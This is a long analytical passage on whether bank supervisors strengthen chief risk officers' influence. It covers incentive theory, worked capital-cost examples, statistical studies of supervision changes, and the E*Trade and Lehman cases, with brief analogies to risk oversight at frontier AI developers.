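Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole developed the best-known account of who should take control of a bank when its results are bad in a 1994 book, and restated it as a model in *Macroeconomic Shocks and Banking Regulation* (2012). In an ordinary company, shareholders have control while results are good, and creditors gain control when results are bad. Creditors are cautious because they are repaid at most what they lent, however well the company does. Managers dislike having cautious people in charge, so they work to avoid bad results. A bank's depositors are too small and scattered to play the creditors' role, and insured depositors have no reason to try, so the supervisor represents them.

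The model also shows why a threat needs someone with a reason to carry it out. A manager chooses whether to make an effort, which is a burden but improves the chance of a good result. The manager doesn't respond to bonuses and cares only about continuing to run the bank undisturbed. After a bad result, whoever controls the bank decides whether to carry on or shrink it. In the model, carrying on is always more profitable at that point, so an owner interested only in future profit would always carry on, and a manager who expects this has no reason to make the effort.

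To make effort worthwhile, the following must hold:

(increase in the chance of a good result) × (chance of intervention after a bad one) × (value to the manager of carrying on) = cost of effort.

Suppose effort raises the chance of a good result from 50 to 80 percent, and the manager values carrying on at 10 and avoiding the effort at 1.5. To make the effort worthwhile for the manager, intervention must follow bad results at least half the time. Only someone who is better off when the bank plays safe will intervene that often, which is why Dewatripont and Tirole give control to the creditors' side after losses. A deposit insurance fund whose aim is to minimize its payouts has the right incentive. In their scheme, if a loss takes the bank below its capital requirement, shareholders must put in new money or give up control.

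In *Financial Regulation*, Tirole uses the same idea to explain why governments supervise pension funds, insurers and even tiny banks, but left investment banks, which had no retail depositors, with little or no regulation. The lack of executive-level CROs at the big Wall Street investment banks in early 2007 fits this account, although traders' habits could explain it equally well. Tirole admits that the idea doesn't explain why the American government rescued investment banks and the parent company of the insurer AIG in 2008. He explains those rescues by the damage that a large failure does to other firms. Rochet adds that supporters of "free banking" reject the assumption that small depositors can't look after themselves.

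### Turning a warning into a price

Capital rules give the chief risk officer (CRO) a cost to charge business lines for. Suppose a business line earns a bank $100 million a year, before $30 million in expected losses to the bank. The CRO dislikes it, partly because a severe loss would also hurt the deposit insurer and other banks. The bank's budget doesn't include those costs, so the bank expects to make $70 million and goes ahead.

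Now suppose the supervisor may respond by adding 0.5 percentage points to the bank's capital requirement. The bank has $400 billion of risk-weighted assets (assets scaled by their riskiness under the rules), so it would need another $2 billion from its owners. If that money costs 6 percentage points more per year than the borrowing it replaces, the add-on costs $120 million a year. The line may no longer be worth having if the bank thinks the add-on is likely enough.

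| Chance of the add-on | Expected cost of extra capital | Expected result of the business line |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $70m gain |
| 40% | $48m | $22m gain |
| About 58% | $70m | Break-even |
| 80% | $96m | $26m loss |
| 100% | $120m | $50m loss |

If the chance that the supervisor will follow through is 80 percent, the CRO can win the argument with arithmetic the chief executive already accepts. Below about 58 percent, the bank goes ahead, even though the risk and the quality of the CRO's analysis are the same. The CRO's influence over this decision comes entirely from the supervisor's reputation for following through.

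At least three of the example's assumptions favor the supervisor, starting with the size of the add-on. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, does require extra capital for individual business lines. According to *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), the report on its yearly review, six banks got add-ons of 10 to 20 basis points, averaging 16, because they had made too little progress in managing leveraged finance, which is lending to companies already heavily in debt. The ECB expects banks to include these loans in their risk appetite frameworks, the limits that a CRO helps to set and enforce. At the example bank, 16 basis points would mean $640 million of capital and a cost of about $38 million a year. Even if that add-on were certain, the line would still make about $32 million. A certain add-on would have to be at least 29 basis points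 to remove the bank's incentive to keep the line.

The 6-point premium is also disputable. Dewatripont and Tirole describe Anat Admati and colleagues' argument that money from outside shareholders isn't expensive for society: a bank with more of it is safer, so each investor should accept a lower return. Dewatripont and Tirole disagree, because in their model the balance between debt and shareholders' money disciplines the manager, and changing it has a cost. For the CRO's purposes, the cost to the bank matters more than the cost to society, and a tax advantage for debt or the expectation of a rescue can make borrowing look cheap to a bank whoever is right. But the result depends on the size of the premium. Below 3.5 points, even a half-point add-on that was sure to be imposed wouldn't stop the line.

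Finally, the example assumes that the bank must raise new money. In mid-2025, banks supervised by the ECB held high-quality capital equal to 16.1 percent of risk-weighted assets, against 11.2 percent in requirements and guidance for 2026. A bank with that much room could absorb a small add-on without raising money. The add-on might still matter to it, because banks like to keep a margin above the minimum, but the cost would be less immediate than the table suggests.

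Small charges may still work. The ECB says the number of banks with leveraged finance add-ons fell from nine to six as some fixed the problems it had found. Those banks may have acted because of the financial cost, because having an add-on was embarrassing, or because they expected harsher measures to follow.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) links capital to the risk function more directly. It addresses weak governance and risk management under Pillar 2B, the part of its framework that deals with a firm's capital buffer (PRA, 2026). This helps a CRO more than a charge on one business line would, because a bank that habitually ignored its CRO could have to hold more capital for that failing as well as for the loans themselves.

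### When the threat loses force

Supervisors often have good reasons not to carry out a threat. Punishing a weak bank may weaken it further, and closing one leaves borrowers without credit. Tarullo describes how, for this reason, the nineteenth-century OCC, which had little legal power short of closure, sometimes spared banks that had broken the law. Threatening closure can therefore be less persuasive than threatening a fine, which a supervisor is more likely to impose.

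The American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s shows how leniency can encourage gambling. After a sharp rise in interest rates and then a recession hurt these mortgage lenders, the authorities lowered required capital ratios and changed accounting rules so that the lenders needed less new money. Dewatripont and Tirole argue that such forbearance leaves owners with little of their own money at stake and a strong incentive to gamble on recovery, and they report that this was widespread. A risk officer who advised caution at one of these lenders would have been asking the owners to give up their best chance of getting anything back.

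Rochet suggests that the main cause of badly managed banking crises may be the authorities' inability to commit themselves in advance, because governments press supervisors to spare particular banks. His remedy is to make supervisors independent, as many countries have done with central banks. In 1991 Congress tried a different remedy, prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories, mainly by capital, and prescribes stronger intervention as a bank falls through them. This should make the threat of intervention more believable, but only once a bank's capital has started to fall, and the CRO usually wants to object before then.

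In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a capital rule that ignores the economic cycle is too harsh in recessions and too lenient in good times, because a boom lifts the results of careless banks along with those of careful ones. A manager who expects a boom can skip the effort of running the bank carefully and count on luck. Rossi says regulators stepped back before 2008. If the model is right, the same rules would probably have given a CRO less help in those years even if regulators had not stepped back.

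Supervisors on both sides of the Atlantic are now concentrating on fewer problems. Becker (2026) reports in *EZB*, a Reuters article from November 2026, that the ECB imposed new qualitative measures (demands for changes other than more capital) on 78 banks that year, and that the number of new measures fell by about half. The ECB says it will prioritize serious weaknesses and use enforcement if banks don't fix them. This could push the chance of action above the break-even point for a CRO who objects to a serious weakness, but it probably pushes the chance below that point for one who wants to stop a small problem from growing.

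Capital rules can also set requirements that don't match the risk. The research Rochet surveys includes models in which badly chosen risk weights push banks toward inefficient portfolios, and one in which a bank that expects trouble meeting a stricter future requirement takes more risk now. In another, tighter requirements or capital-based premiums sometimes increase risk, though never when the requirements are strict enough. A CRO whose best argument is the capital requirement has a weak case when that requirement is too low, because the head of the business can point to the low risk weight as evidence that the loans are safe.

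### Without deposit insurance

Deposit insurance encourages shareholders to gamble, and a supervisor backs the CRO partly to restrain them. The insurance also gives the supervisor more leverage, because it makes deposits cheap relative to owners' money and so makes a demand for more owners' money costly. Some of the $120 million in the example may therefore reflect the same subsidy that made the bank too willing to take risks.

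A frontier AI developer has no insured deposits. Its investors can lose their money, so they have more reason than an insured depositor to ask what the AI-lab risk officer thinks, at least about dangers to the company. In that respect the officer starts from a better position than a CRO. Tirole's account of 2008 is a reason for some caution, since investment banks had no insured depositors either and most were still rescued. If investors came to believe that a government would never let the developer fail, they would have less reason to ask.

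The officer also loses the support that deposit insurance brings. *Shadow Banking and the Four Pillars of Traditional Financial Intermediation* (Farhi and Tirole, 2017) treats deposit insurance, access to public emergency funding, prudential supervision and lending to small businesses as belonging together. A bank that wants the public support has to accept the examiners. Tarullo notes that the Federal Reserve's early influence as a supervisor depended on its ability to offer or withhold emergency loans. A supervisor can't threaten to withdraw such support from a developer that doesn't receive it.

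So the argument for outside backing at an AI developer has to rest on harm to third parties. Tarullo makes a similar argument about banks, saying that their failures cause losses to society beyond those of the shareholders, and that banks therefore leave these wider losses out of their calculations. Suppose a new AI model would earn its developer $100 million, with an expected loss of $30 million to the developer and $200 million to other people. The developer, like the bank, expects to gain $70 million, and attentive investors won't change its mind because they don't bear the $200 million loss.

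Lawsuits could make a developer account for some of that harm, but only up to what it can pay. If a developer worth $50 billion caused $80 billion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most $50 billion and the victims would bear the other $30 billion. This is Merton's payoff again, with the public as an insurer that collects no premium. Compulsory liability insurance or reserves might put a price on this risk for developers, as capital rules do for banks.

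Rochet distinguishes protecting depositors, which a common agent watching the bank for them could in principle do privately, from protecting the whole financial system, which is a public good that people will leave others to pay for. Harm from an AI model to the general public is closer to the second case, so the argument for a public authority is, if anything, stronger than it is for a small bank. The harm is much harder to estimate, though. A bank supervisor who wants to price office loans can use data from past property crashes, but there is no comparable record to support the $200 million.

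### When the supervisor replaces the officer's judgment

Outside pressure might replace a bank's own judgment rather than add to it, contrary to what has been assumed so far. A risk team that spends more time preparing for examiners has less time to study the loans. Business heads may start to treat the examiner's silence as approval, and ask the CRO why the bank should worry about something the supervisor hasn't mentioned. A board that mainly wants to avoid supervisory findings may then hire a CRO who is good at avoiding them, and over time the job may become mostly compliance.

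The worked example already shows this tendency, because the CRO won at 80 percent by predicting what the supervisor would do, without persuading anyone that the business was unsound. Suppose another business line earns $100 million and carries $110 million of expected loss to the bank, but is in an area examiners rarely look at. A bank that used its own judgment would refuse it, but one that had learned to consider only what the supervisor would do would accept it and expect to lose $10 million a year.

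Older styles of supervision may have encouraged this. Rochet describes the traditional approach in many countries as extremely paternalistic, with supervisors telling banks what to do and protecting them from competition in return for favours to the government. Tarullo's complaint about standard procedures gives the objection some indirect support. If these procedures discourage examiners from using their own judgment, they could plausibly do the same to the risk officers who have to answer the examiners. But this is an analogy, since Tarullo's conclusion is about supervisors.

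The objection is weaker when a bank has little judgment to displace. In the two-portfolio example, the owners wanted the risky loans because the insurer would bear part of the loss, so they had no caution for a supervisor's pressure to displace. Such pressure does the most damage at a bank with a capable CRO and a board that already listens, because it lets the board replace its own judgment with an easier question.

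Dewatripont and Tirole's scheme avoids some of the damage by limiting when the outsider takes charge. Shareholders keep control while the bank performs well, so the bank keeps using its own judgment, and the depositors' representative steps in only after losses. The new American tests for supervisory findings move partly in this direction by requiring examiners to connect a bad practice to financial harm. But a CRO's hardest arguments come when profits are good and the losses are still hypothetical. If the supervisor holds back at that stage, the CRO has to argue alone, but stepping in early risks teaching the bank to wait for instructions instead of using its own judgment.

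## Statistical studies of what happens when supervision changes

Theory doesn't settle whether supervisors make banks safer. A simple comparison would make supervision look ineffective, because examiners spend more time at troubled banks. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that banks with poor ratings took up two to three times as many of the Federal Reserve's supervisory hours as highly rated banks. To measure supervision's effect, researchers need cases in which it changed for reasons unrelated to the bank's condition. Three studies use such cases, and a fourth examines what happened when the law required banks to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) while supervision continued.

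### An office move in 1983

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts. The bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas was in Little Rock until 1983, when it moved to Dallas. The official reason for the move was Dallas's airport. Texas had wanted the bank in Dallas since the 1950s, and an Arkansas senator who had reportedly resisted the move had died some years earlier.

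*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned rather than move. Almost all of the eleven who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants. The two remaining field supervisors split nearly 500 thrifts between them. Later in the savings and loan crisis, a normal workload was no more than three. The people who left were the ones who could take a concern to a thrift's board. A separate corps of examiners checked the thrifts' books for technical breaches but had no power to judge the quality of loans or ask for corrections. The number of examinations also fell by 28 percent, and many of those that remained were part-day visits.

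The rules for federally chartered thrifts stayed the same in every district, so the move tests supervision separately from regulation. Kandrac and Schlusche used a method called difference in differences:

effect = (change in the district that lost its supervisors) − (change in the other districts).

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected thrifts nationwide, such as a fall in interest rates. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the move, as they did in the year before it.

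The study covers federally chartered thrifts from the end of 1981 to mid-1985. Its main measure is the share of assets in commercial property loans, land and construction loans, and subsidiaries' property ventures. Congress had recently given thrifts more freedom to make these investments, and few thrift managers knew much about them. The share rose by about 5 percentage points more in the affected district than elsewhere, or about 3.5 points more after adjusting for local economies and the thrifts' finances. The gap kept growing and passed 7 points by the end of 1985. Early in 1986 the other eleven regional banks agreed to lend 250 staff for a six-week inspection of the district, and the extra risk-taking stopped.

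By the mid-1980s the average thrift's net worth was about 3.5 percent of assets by the regulators' measure. If the additional investments amounted to seven percent of assets, losing half their value would have wiped out that net worth. Kandrac and Schlusche found that thrifts in the district became more likely to fail. The failures also cost the insurance fund more, partly because insolvent thrifts stayed open longer.

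This case comes close to separating the supervisor's influence from the board's, because the move took away the supervisors and left the thrifts' own management in place. If internal caution had been enough, risky lending should not have risen so much. The oil boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana seems unlikely to explain the rise. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Leaving out Texas barely changes the result, and similar commercial banks in the same region, which had other supervisors, showed no such pattern.

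The study covers only one event in one district, and anything else that affected the district's thrifts but not its commercial banks would look the same in the data. It shows that boards and executives took more risk once the supervisors had gone. But the title of chief risk officer was still ten years away, so the study can't show whether a good risk officer would have stopped them.

### Ranking high in a small district

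Hirtle and colleagues studied a more recent and less drastic difference in supervision. The Federal Reserve's twelve districts have kept their 1913 boundaries, although banking has since moved around the country. At the end of 2014, the largest bank holding company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion of assets, and the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A $20 billion bank would rank near the top in St. Louis but well down the list in New York. If each district's managers concentrate on their own biggest banks, two similar banks will get different amounts of attention because of where their headquarters are.

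The Fed's confidential time records for 2006 to 2014 show that roughly the five largest banks in each district received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity, performance and ratings would predict. Hirtle and colleagues then compared top-ranked banks with similar, lower-ranked banks in other districts from 1991 to 2014. They matched each of 2,959 quarterly observations of top-ranked banks to two from lower-ranked banks.

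Top-ranked banks had about a quarter fewer nonperforming loans (loans on which borrowers have fallen well behind) than their matches, though this difference is only weakly significant. The evidence on earnings volatility is stronger. Top-ranked banks' return on assets varied only about 60 percent as much as their matches'. The differences were larger in downturns. Top-ranked banks' profits and growth were no lower. Twenty percent more supervisory hours were associated with earnings that were an estimated 9 to 10 percent less volatile.

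The two groups had similar capital ratios, so these banks were not safer because they held more capital. The supervisor's ability to make capital expensive, which gave the CRO a winning argument in the example of the $100 million business line, therefore probably doesn't explain the result. The groups differed in how their loans and earnings behaved, as one would expect if somebody inside the bank was turning down bad loans more often. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervision may lead to "more weight being given inside the firm to concerns of risk managers." That is almost exactly the claim about CROs, but they offer it as a possible mechanism and don't test it. They also suggest that examiners' requests may push banks to buy better data systems, and that examiners may pass on good practice from one bank to another. Either could produce the same figures without anyone paying more attention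 to the CRO.

The study has other limits. Being among the largest banks in a district may bring loyal customers and pricing power as well as more attention from examiners. The authors matched banks on their share of local deposits, but they accept that competition and the value of a bank's franchise could explain some of the result. The very largest banks were left out because no lower-ranked bank resembled them. The largest top-ranked bank with a match had just under $100 billion of assets, the level at which Regulation YY's full requirements, including a CRO, now begin. The authors also work for the New York Fed, which supervises banks, and Kandrac and Schlusche work for the Federal Reserve Board. Their employment is no reason to dismiss the results, but outsiders can't easily check an analysis of confidential time records.

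### When a different examiner arrives

The supervisor's toughness may matter as much as the hours of supervision. Under a 1994 law, many state-chartered banks alternate between a state examiner and a federal one, from the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule that doesn't depend on the bank's condition. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare the same banks under state and federal examiners from 1996 to 2010.

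Federal examiners were consistently harsher than state examiners. They made 62 percent of all downgrades in CAMELS ratings and 69 percent of downgrades to a score of 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades. The gap appeared in all six components but was widest for management, where examiners have the most discretion and are most likely to mark a bank down for overriding its CRO. If a CRO at one of these banks warned that the examiner would object, the warning might have been right under a federal examiner one year and wrong under a state examiner the next, even if the bank's loans hadn't changed.

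Banks also changed their behavior slightly. After a federal examination, they reported more capital, lower profits and more bad loans, but their lending did not grow more slowly. Each additional quarter under a federal examiner moved these figures by 3 to 5 percent of a bank's usual variation. Some of the changes began before the federal examiner arrived, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret partly as window dressing. This is mildly encouraging for a CRO, because executives evidently think about the next examination, and a warning about the examiner is useful when they do. But they may respond by adjusting the accounts without changing the loans.

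The increase in bad loans seems to contradict Hirtle and colleagues, who found fewer of them at closely supervised banks. A tough examiner probably makes a bank admit to old bad loans first, while years of close supervision lead it to make fewer new ones. After supervision changes, reported losses can therefore move at first in the opposite direction to their long-term trend.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that states with more lenient examiners, relative to federal ones, had more bank failures. This is weaker evidence than the comparison within banks, because states differ in many other ways. State examiners were especially lenient when the local economy was weak, and local unemployment was the strongest predictor of leniency. This fits the theory that supervisors back down when carrying out a threat would hurt borrowers. Leniency was also linked to a lack of money and trained staff,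 but Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the suspicion that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

The study covered mostly very small, healthy banks. Only banks with one of the top two ratings took part in the rotation, and in 1996 the average bank had $95 million of assets in the FDIC group and $160 million in the Federal Reserve group. No American rule has ever required a bank of that size to have a CRO. Each examiner's turn was short, so the study provides little evidence about what a decade of lenient supervision would do.

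### Making the post compulsory

In these three studies, banks took more risk, or at least reported less of it, when supervision was weaker. In a Cleveland Fed working paper, Balasubramanyan and colleagues study a change in the risk officer's post rather than in supervision, using the Dodd-Frank mandates for risk committees and CROs. Their sample is 94 listed banks from 2005 to 2015, and their main measure of risk is how much a bank's share price moves from day to day.

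Risk at the 14 banks that had to create a risk committee changed about as much as at the 38 banks that already had one. At the four banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer, risk rose relative to the 19 that already had one. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 23 percent of the typical bank's risk.

The evidence that compulsory CROs increased risk at their banks is weak. The share prices of the 19 comparison banks swung more during the financial crisis and so had more room to settle afterwards, which would make the four banks with new CROs look riskier by comparison. The increase is no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 are left out, and it isn't significant in forecasts of default or in derivatives trading either. Only three usable banks were near the $50 billion threshold for a CRO, too few for the intended comparison of banks just above and just below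 it.

Appointing a chief risk officer (CRO) might make no difference for several reasons. Balasubramanyan and colleagues quote a worry that Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli raised in 2013, that banks appoint risk managers "without giving them any real powers, merely to satisfy bank supervisors." If so, supervisors get banks to create the post but not to listen to the person who holds it. Balasubramanyan and colleagues wonder how likely this is when supervisors are watching the bank. They also suggest that banks looked harder at their risks, and that some then decided to take more while others took less. Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), a summary of a later version of the paper, adds that the banks with the most to gain may have appointed a CRO before the law required it.

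Another possible explanation is that supervisors were already stopping the loans that a new CRO would have opposed. In that case, the CRO adds little at a supervised bank but might add a great deal at a firm with no supervisor. The paper's evidence can't show whether CROs had little effect because they lacked power or because supervisors were already doing the same work.

| | Supervisors present | Supervisors mostly gone |
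|---|---|---|
| **CRO in post** | All 23 large banks after the mandate (Balasubramanyan and colleagues) | None |
| **No CRO** | Four of those banks before the mandate | The five-state district's thrifts, 1983 to 1985 (Kandrac and Schlusche) |

To find out whether a CRO depends on the supervisor, one would compare the two cells in the top row, but one of them is empty. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compare the two cells on the left and find that adding a CRO had no visible benefit, even with supervisors nearby. This is some evidence against expecting much from the post alone.

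The thrifts in Kandrac and Schlusche's study moved along the bottom row. Together, the two results suggest that pressure from supervisors matters more than an extra title on the organization chart, and I give that conclusion moderate weight.

 The comparison is loose, though, because thirty years and a great deal of capital separate a 1983 thrift from a $50 billion bank.

### The officer's influence

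All four studies measure what happened to the bank or its rating, not how often a risk officer's objection changed a decision, so they don't directly test whether supervision makes banks listen to their CROs.

Ellul and Yerramilli came closer to measuring the officer's standing. They built an index from six facts about a bank's risk committee and its CRO, including whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives. As Balasubramanyan and colleagues report, banks with a higher score took less risk. This suggests that the CRO's standing matters, even if simply having a CRO doesn't. But the index doesn't show whether a high score came from a supervisor's pressure, a cautious board or a chief executive who happened to value the CRO.

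Research on penalties has the same gap. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, describes work by Delis and colleagues in which bank risk fell after public enforcement orders. *Enforcement actions and bank behavior* sorts sanctions into four classes by how closely they concern a bank's soundness, and examines capital, risk and performance. Neither result shows whether the CRO of a penalized bank got a raise, got more staff or was listened to more.

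Researchers could fill part of this gap with existing methods by comparing CROs' pay, relative to their chief executives', at top-ranked banks in small Federal Reserve districts and at the matched banks elsewhere. If supervision strengthens the CRO, relative pay should be higher at the top-ranked banks. Pay is an imperfect measure of influence, since a bank may pay well for someone who is good at handling examiners and still ignore their advice on loans. Records of how often the bank approved exceptions to its risk limits over the CRO's objection would be much better, but banks rarely publish them.

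### The American cutbacks as a test

The United States is now reducing supervision at many banks with chief risk officers (CROs), which could begin to provide the missing evidence on what happens when such banks are supervised less. Risk.net's *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* reports that all three federal bank supervisors are cutting staff and narrowing their remits. The new limits on supervisory findings take effect at the OCC and the FDIC in November 2026. These reductions are much milder than the loss of nearly every supervisor in a district, but they affect far more banks.

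Formal enforcement has also declined. According to GARP, an association of risk professionals, the federal agencies took 23 percent fewer formal actions in 2023–2025 than in 2017–2019, and the Federal Reserve took nearly 50 percent fewer. Most of the 2023–2025 period came before the current cutbacks, so the cutbacks can't explain the whole decline. Fewer actions could also mean that banks behaved better. GARP argues that business units demand speed when public penalties stop, which fits the claim about CROs, but risk professionals have an interest in saying so.

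According to the Risk.net article, supervisors with fewer examiners may rely more on banks' internal auditors, the third line of defence. Business units would then have more reason to press auditors to soften their criticism, because it would be more likely to reach the supervisor. "Everyone pays lip service to audits being independent," one person told Risk.net. Relying on auditors would also replace the CRO's outside ally with another employee of the same bank. A strong audit team that reports to the board might still be a useful ally, particularly if its findings go to an examiner who acts on them. So far these are warnings from regulators and risk managers, and they don't establish that auditors have given in to pressure.

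It is too early to tell how the cutbacks have affected risk officers' influence, and the earlier studies suggest that the first results could be misleading. In the 1980s, the gap in risky lending took about two years to reach its full size. Hirtle and colleagues found that supervision helped most in downturns, so lighter supervision may look harmless until the next downturn. If lenient examiners let banks delay reporting bad loans, as Agarwal and colleagues' results imply, weaker supervision could at first improve reported loan quality.

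A useful test would need a comparison group, which is harder to find when all the federal agencies are cutting back supervision at once. New York-chartered banks are still one candidate. Because state examiners tend to be more lenient, researchers should look at how the gap in risk between New York and national banks changes, not just at which group is riskier. They could also compare banks just above and just below the size limit for the longer examination cycle. Hirtle and colleagues cite earlier research by Rezende and Wu that used such a limit and found lower loan losses and higher profits where the law required more frequent examinations.

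Either comparison would still measure the bank's risk. To learn about the officer, researchers would have to ask CROs and business heads the same questions before and after the change: how many limit exceptions the bank approved, how many of those the CRO opposed, and who had the final say. Answers collected only after a bank has failed would be much less reliable, because everyone involved would have a reason to remember objecting.

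## Accounts from inside firms under strong, weak and voluntary supervision

Testimony, bankruptcy investigations and recollections from inside firms are less rigorous than statistical studies, but they record who objected, to whom, and whether anyone listened. The firms discussed here had very different supervisors, so comparing them helps show how much a chief risk officer (CRO) relied on outside backing.

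### E*Trade under new supervisors

When Paul Brandow joined E*Trade in 2008, its dedicated risk function had two people, including him. E*Trade was an online broker that also owned a bank, and its investments had nearly destroyed it. The risk function was down to one person at the end of 2009 but had grown to more than 160 by the end of 2015, not counting compliance staff. Brandow, who was chief risk officer during the rebuilding, gives these figures in James Lam and Jim Trotta's account, *The Triumvirate of Risk Oversight*. Lam chaired the board's risk committee from November 2012, and Trotta was E*Trade's lead examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond.

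E*Trade changed supervisors between those dates. The Office of Thrift Supervision closed in 2011, and the Federal Reserve and the OCC took over. Trotta says the change was sudden and the new emphasis on risk management was a stark difference. By late 2012 the company was operating under a memorandum of understanding with each agency. This is a written agreement to fix specified problems, less formal than an enforcement order. Both agreements also restricted E*Trade's growth, and the agencies lifted them in 2015.

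The case is unusually helpful because Brandow worked under both sets of supervisors, so his own skill can't easily explain why he had almost no staff in 2009 and a large department six years later. But the new supervisors weren't the only change. Brandow lists the market collapse, the Dodd-Frank Act, federal stress tests and the company's own troubles among the pressures to build a proper risk function. He began building it in 2010, before the new agencies arrived, though he says the work started in earnest only in 2011. Some of the growth came from moving the existing credit and interest-rate risk teams into his department, and he doesn't say how many people that added.

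The board changed as well. An activist investor had put billions into the company and taken seats on the board and its risk committee. An investor with that much at stake has good reason to care about losses without pressure from an examiner. Lam joined as the board's risk expert, and other directors with risk experience followed.

Trotta says he deliberately started with the board because he expected that directors who were held accountable for risk would recruit a strong committee chair, who would then support Brandow. He also pushed for an outside firm to assess the board. If he is right about his own part, the examiner strengthened the CRO mainly by strengthening the directors the CRO reported to. The rival explanation of a CRO's authority would give these directors the credit, but on Trotta's account even Brandow would have found it hard to separate the board's influence from the supervisor's.

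One of Lam's first acts was to write into the risk committee's charter that management needed the committee's approval to appoint or dismiss the CRO, or to change the CRO's role or pay. The committee and management also evaluated the CRO's performance together each year. Lam apparently did this before the OCC's 2014 heightened standards, which included similar protection. He says that Brandow afterwards brought him problems, even very sensitive ones, promptly and candidly.

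The examiners also received Brandow's reports, since the regulators were routinely given all of the company's risk documents. From late 2013 the reports opened with a summary, signed by him, of how much risk the company was running and whether it was within the limits the board had approved. An executive who wanted to exceed a limit would have known that the examiners would read Brandow's opinion of it.

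None of this shows that Brandow won arguments because of the examiners. E*Trade cut its risks sharply, but he says management had already decided to return to the brokerage business before the memorandums. The clearest dispute he describes came later, when the company had recovered and the board wanted to invest in more than government securities. Brandow resisted, and began to feel that the board and management thought the risk function "unreasonably stubborn". They eventually agreed on a more cautious investment programme, which he credits to his own teams and the treasury staff. By then he also regularly sounded out examiners before the company committed to taking more risk, so the supervisor may have had some influence.

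Examiners could also weaken the risk function. Trotta's successor thought a senior member of Brandow's team had been misleading about why a risk measure had changed, which led to the first MRA in years. Brandow believed his colleague had been careless at most. The MRA still caused tension with the board and made the colleague less effective, and Brandow needed time to repair the damage. A CRO who relies on the supervisor's good opinion can lose standing inside the bank when that opinion changes.

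This account comes from three people describing their own success, and each praises the other two. Morgan Stanley bought E*Trade for $13 billion in 2020, so there was no failure to explain to Congress. The staffing numbers and the charter clause are more reliable than the three's judgment of how well they worked together.

### Lehman's limits

Lehman Brothers had about 450 risk professionals in 2008, and people in the industry widely considered its risk function among the best, according to the *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010). The bankruptcy court appointed Valukas to investigate after Lehman failed, and he did not work for a supervisor. Lehman had a CRO, Madelyn Antoncic, although American Banker had found no executive-level CRO in the firm's early-2007 filings.

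Her main tool was a measure called risk appetite. It combined several kinds of risk into the amount Lehman was prepared to lose in a year while still paying its staff adequately and giving shareholders a minimally acceptable return. At the end of 2006, management raised the firm-wide limit for the coming year from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion, although Antoncic had argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion. Management also stopped enforcing a limit on the size of single transactions, which had kept Lehman out of profitable deals. Antoncic wanted to keep that limit. Even the support of Alex Kirk, the head of the credit business, wasn't enough to save it, and Richard Fuld, the chief executive, and two senior colleagues overruled them both.

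In May 2007 Lehman committed to buying a stake in Archstone, an apartment company, although it was clear beforehand that the deal would break the firm's risk limits. Lehman then raised the limits. Valukas (2010), in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, told Congress that the firm's models had calculated its risks accurately and produced warnings. Better analysis from Antoncic would probably not have changed the decision, because senior management knew it was exceeding the limits and expected the deals to make money.

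In July 2007 Antoncic and a colleague told staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Lehman's supervisor, that risk appetite was a hard limit on the firm's risk-taking. In October the staff learned that Lehman was more than 20 percent over a limit it had recently raised. They asked whether Lehman had reported the excess to the right people internally, and took no further action. SEC representatives later told Valukas that they did not think it was their role to substitute their judgment for management's. A supervisor that checks only whether a firm followed its procedures can't do much for a CRO whose firm follows them and then raises the limit.

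Even the SEC's rule that the risk function be independent had little effect at Lehman. Valukas found that in 2006 and 2007 the risk function, under Antoncic, reported to the head of a business line. On 1 December 2007 Antoncic moved to a post in charge of relations with policymakers, and Chris O'Meara, the chief financial officer, took over risk management (RTTNews, *Lehman Shifts CFO Chris O'Meara To Head Global Risk Management*). O'Meara's finance department had been calculating the firm-wide limit, with some input from the risk group.

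After the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, the SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed teams inside Lehman and soon had daily reports on its liquidity. Lehman failed several stress tests in May and June, but neither agency ordered it to do anything. In June the SEC learned that Lehman was counting a $2 billion deposit at Citibank as cash it could use freely. The SEC disagreed but did not make Lehman correct the figure. The New York Fed considered itself a lender to Lehman and left regulation to the SEC. Having inspectors on site gave Lehman's risk managers little help when neither agency would order the firm to act.

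### Was voluntary supervision to blame?

The SEC supervised Lehman's parent company through the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, which began in 2004. The European Union had decided that large financial groups operating there must have a supervisor for the whole group, and American investment banks had none. The SEC offered to be that supervisor for banks that volunteered, and the five largest did. In a May 2008 statement, SEC chairman Christopher Cox pointed out that no American law required these banks to measure capital or maintain liquidity across the whole group.

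Eleven days after Lehman's bankruptcy, Cox blamed the programme's design. "Voluntary regulation does not work," he said in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008). He argued that the banks' freedom to leave weakened the programme's perceived mandate, and so its effectiveness. This is plausible, because a supervisor that expects to lose the firm if it pushes too hard has a reason not to push, and the firm's executives will know that. Voluntary oversight of AI developers has the same weakness.

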